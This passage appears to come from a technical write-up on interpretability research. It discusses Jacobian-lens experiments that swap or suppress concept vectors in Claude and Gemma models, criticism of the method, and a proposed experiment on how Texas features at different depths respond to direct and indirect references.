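One test prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" isn't in the prompt, but it appears among the lens's top words in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token, Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the bridge entity with a random one of the same kind. The top answer was correct for the new entity in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

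The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without any second hop. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, such as "8" for "6". In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge entity took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer.

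A second control used a representation of the bridge entity that did not come from the lens. The researchers averaged the residual stream over prompts that implied the same entity in different ways and subtracted the average over all entities. They then split the result into a sum of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The sum explained only about 10–15% of the result's variance. The table shows how often each swap changed the answer as intended on 90 two-hop prompts.

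| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The two words' lens vectors | 60% |
| The part made of lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last two rows are also relevant to self-repair. Changing the remainder alone often worked, but mostly because later layers converted it back into the lens's form; preventing this conversion removed most of the effect. A later layer can thus restore a representation that a researcher left out of an intervention, and holding later activations fixed can reveal this.

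The arithmetic prompt shows that a concept's effect can depend on the step at which it appears. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead favoured 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. This is probably because 63 is present before the model doubles the value when it replaces 21, but mostly appears after the doubling when it replaces 42.

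### One concept with different roles at different depths

The most relevant experiment for same-entity features used sentences that imply something without naming it, such as "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower". The researchers asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. They then removed the lens vectors for "France" from either an earlier or a later band of layers. The table summarises the results for 63 such items, with layers as percentages of the model's depth.

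| Layers changed | When asked to name the country | When asked to name a different country |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54% | Little change | The model wrongly named the implied country about five times as often |
| 75–92% | The model named it less often | The model named it even less often than before |

Removing the "France" vector from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France". Removing it from the earlier layers left the model able to name France, but much worse at avoiding the name. Suppressing another country's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

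This is direct evidence that one concept can have different roles at different depths, even when the prompt refers to it in the same indirect way. It supports treating early and late features as separate when they affect different behaviour. It doesn't show that early features respond to fewer kinds of reference than late ones, because every test sentence referred to the concept indirectly and the experiment used word vectors instead of learned features.

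### Limits and criticism of the lens

The lens's readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The researchers don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them. If the same is true of Gemma 2 2B, the noisy layers would include 4 and 7, whose Texas features are among the most interesting for the depth hypothesis.

The lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so it may have one for "Texas" but has none for "New Mexico", which takes at least two tokens. Swaps can also fail for other reasons. When the researchers tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 42 of 48 country swaps worked but none of the 48 number swaps did. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. A failed swap might mean the model doesn't use the concept, or that it stores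 it in a different direction.

Two later papers help explain what the lens selects. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that, in open models, the lens favours signals that grow across layers and behave consistently across tokens and contexts. The lens could therefore easily miss a brief signal that only one later layer uses. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of token pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' strength, and proposes leaving out the rest as noise.

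In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda finds the evidence for intermediate concepts convincing and reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda also considers a rival explanation of the two-hop results, in which the model gets Paris by combining a general "Frenchness" with a request for a capital, without first identifying France. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well, as Nanda saw on some Qwen prompts. The difference in timing in Claude counts against this explanation for Claude, but it may hold for some questions in other models.

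Nanda also expects noise to be a bigger problem for interventions than for reading concepts. An imperfect Texas vector removes only part of the concept, and using more of it to compensate also adds more of its error.

Much of the other criticism concerns Anthropic's comparison with human consciousness. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* argues that the method gives an unfalsifiable measure of consciousness, but this objection has little bearing on whether a swap changes an answer. Two objections that *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* attributes to the writer Erik Hoel are more relevant. One is that the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure, and the other is that the researchers drew the boundaries between groups of layers after seeing the data. The researchers acknowledge both points, but their comparisons still favour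 the new lens, since removing its vectors on two-hop prompts changed the output about twice as much as removing logit lens vectors.

### A test for Texas features

None of these experiments compares how Texas features at different depths respond to direct and indirect references. Gemma 2 2B would be a good model to test first, because its Dallas graph already has Texas features at six layers. Per-layer transcoders would work better than a CLT, which might replace late features with early ones. They would also avoid double counting within a single feature, since each of their features writes to only one layer.

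The direct prompt would be "Fact: the capital of Texas is", and the indirect ones would describe Texas as the state containing Dallas, Houston, Lubbock or El Paso. The researcher would collect Texas features from the graphs for both kinds of prompt, because a feature that responds only to the name can't appear in the graph for the Dallas prompt. The researcher would then repeat the test for other states, using only prompts the model answers correctly.

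For each prompt, the researcher would record the capital that the model names and how strongly it prefers "Austin" to $K$ other state capitals:

$$m=z_{\text{Austin}}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_{c_k}$$

Here $z$ is a word's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Suppressing feature $i$ changes $m$, and dividing that change by the effect of suppressing all the Texas features together gives the feature's share:

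$$S_i=\frac{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{without }i}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{without all}}}$$

This share helps to control for the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If "Austin" remains likely after the researcher suppresses every known Texas feature, the share excludes the remaining preference, which could come from the shortcut or from Texas information that the transcoders missed. If suppressing all the known Texas features barely changes $m$, the researcher can't learn much about their roles from this prompt.

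The next table gives invented shares for an early and a late feature under each explanation. The shares can add up to more than 1 because features in a chain carry some of the same evidence.

| Explanation | Early, direct prompt | Early, indirect prompt | Late, direct prompt | Late, indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features detect different references | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The late feature only amplifies the early one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

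The experiment would need several controls:

- **Strength.** The residual stream grows with depth, so a change of fixed size matters less in later layers. The researcher would set each feature to zero first, then repeat the test with changes that are the same fraction of the stream's length at every layer. Suppressing unrelated features by equal amounts would show how much damage any such change causes.
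- **The shortcut.** Replacing the Texas features with California features would provide a second check. The shortcut from Dallas favours "Austin", so it can't explain a rise in "Sacramento".
- **Self-repair.** The researcher would suppress each early feature twice, once with the later Texas features free to respond and once with them held at the values they take when the early feature is set to zero and its effects spread one layer at a time, without any recovery. A larger effect in the second case would point to self-repair.
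- **Attention.** Running the test with attention patterns both fixed and free would show whether a feature matters partly by changing where the model attends.

Controlling for self-repair requires estimating how the later features would respond without recovery, which the transcoders can do only approximately. A simpler control would hold the later features at zero, but this would also remove any evidence they get from other sources.

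Equal shares on both kinds of prompt would support amplification, but they could also arise if the early feature identified Texas and the late one prepared the capital lookup. The researcher could separate these possibilities by suppressing the late feature and strengthening the early one. This should restore "Austin" if the late feature only amplifies the signal, but should help much less if the late feature has a different function. Questions about the largest city or the governor of the same state would show whether either feature matters only for capitals.

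Suppressing an inactive feature can't change anything, so the zero in the first row of the table would show that the early feature doesn't respond to the description, but not what would happen if it did. To find out, the researcher could take indirect questions that the model gets wrong and switch the feature on at "Dallas", with the activation it normally has on "Texas". If this corrected the answers more often than switching on other features in the same layer did, it would show that the model could use an early Texas signal but hadn't produced one from the description.
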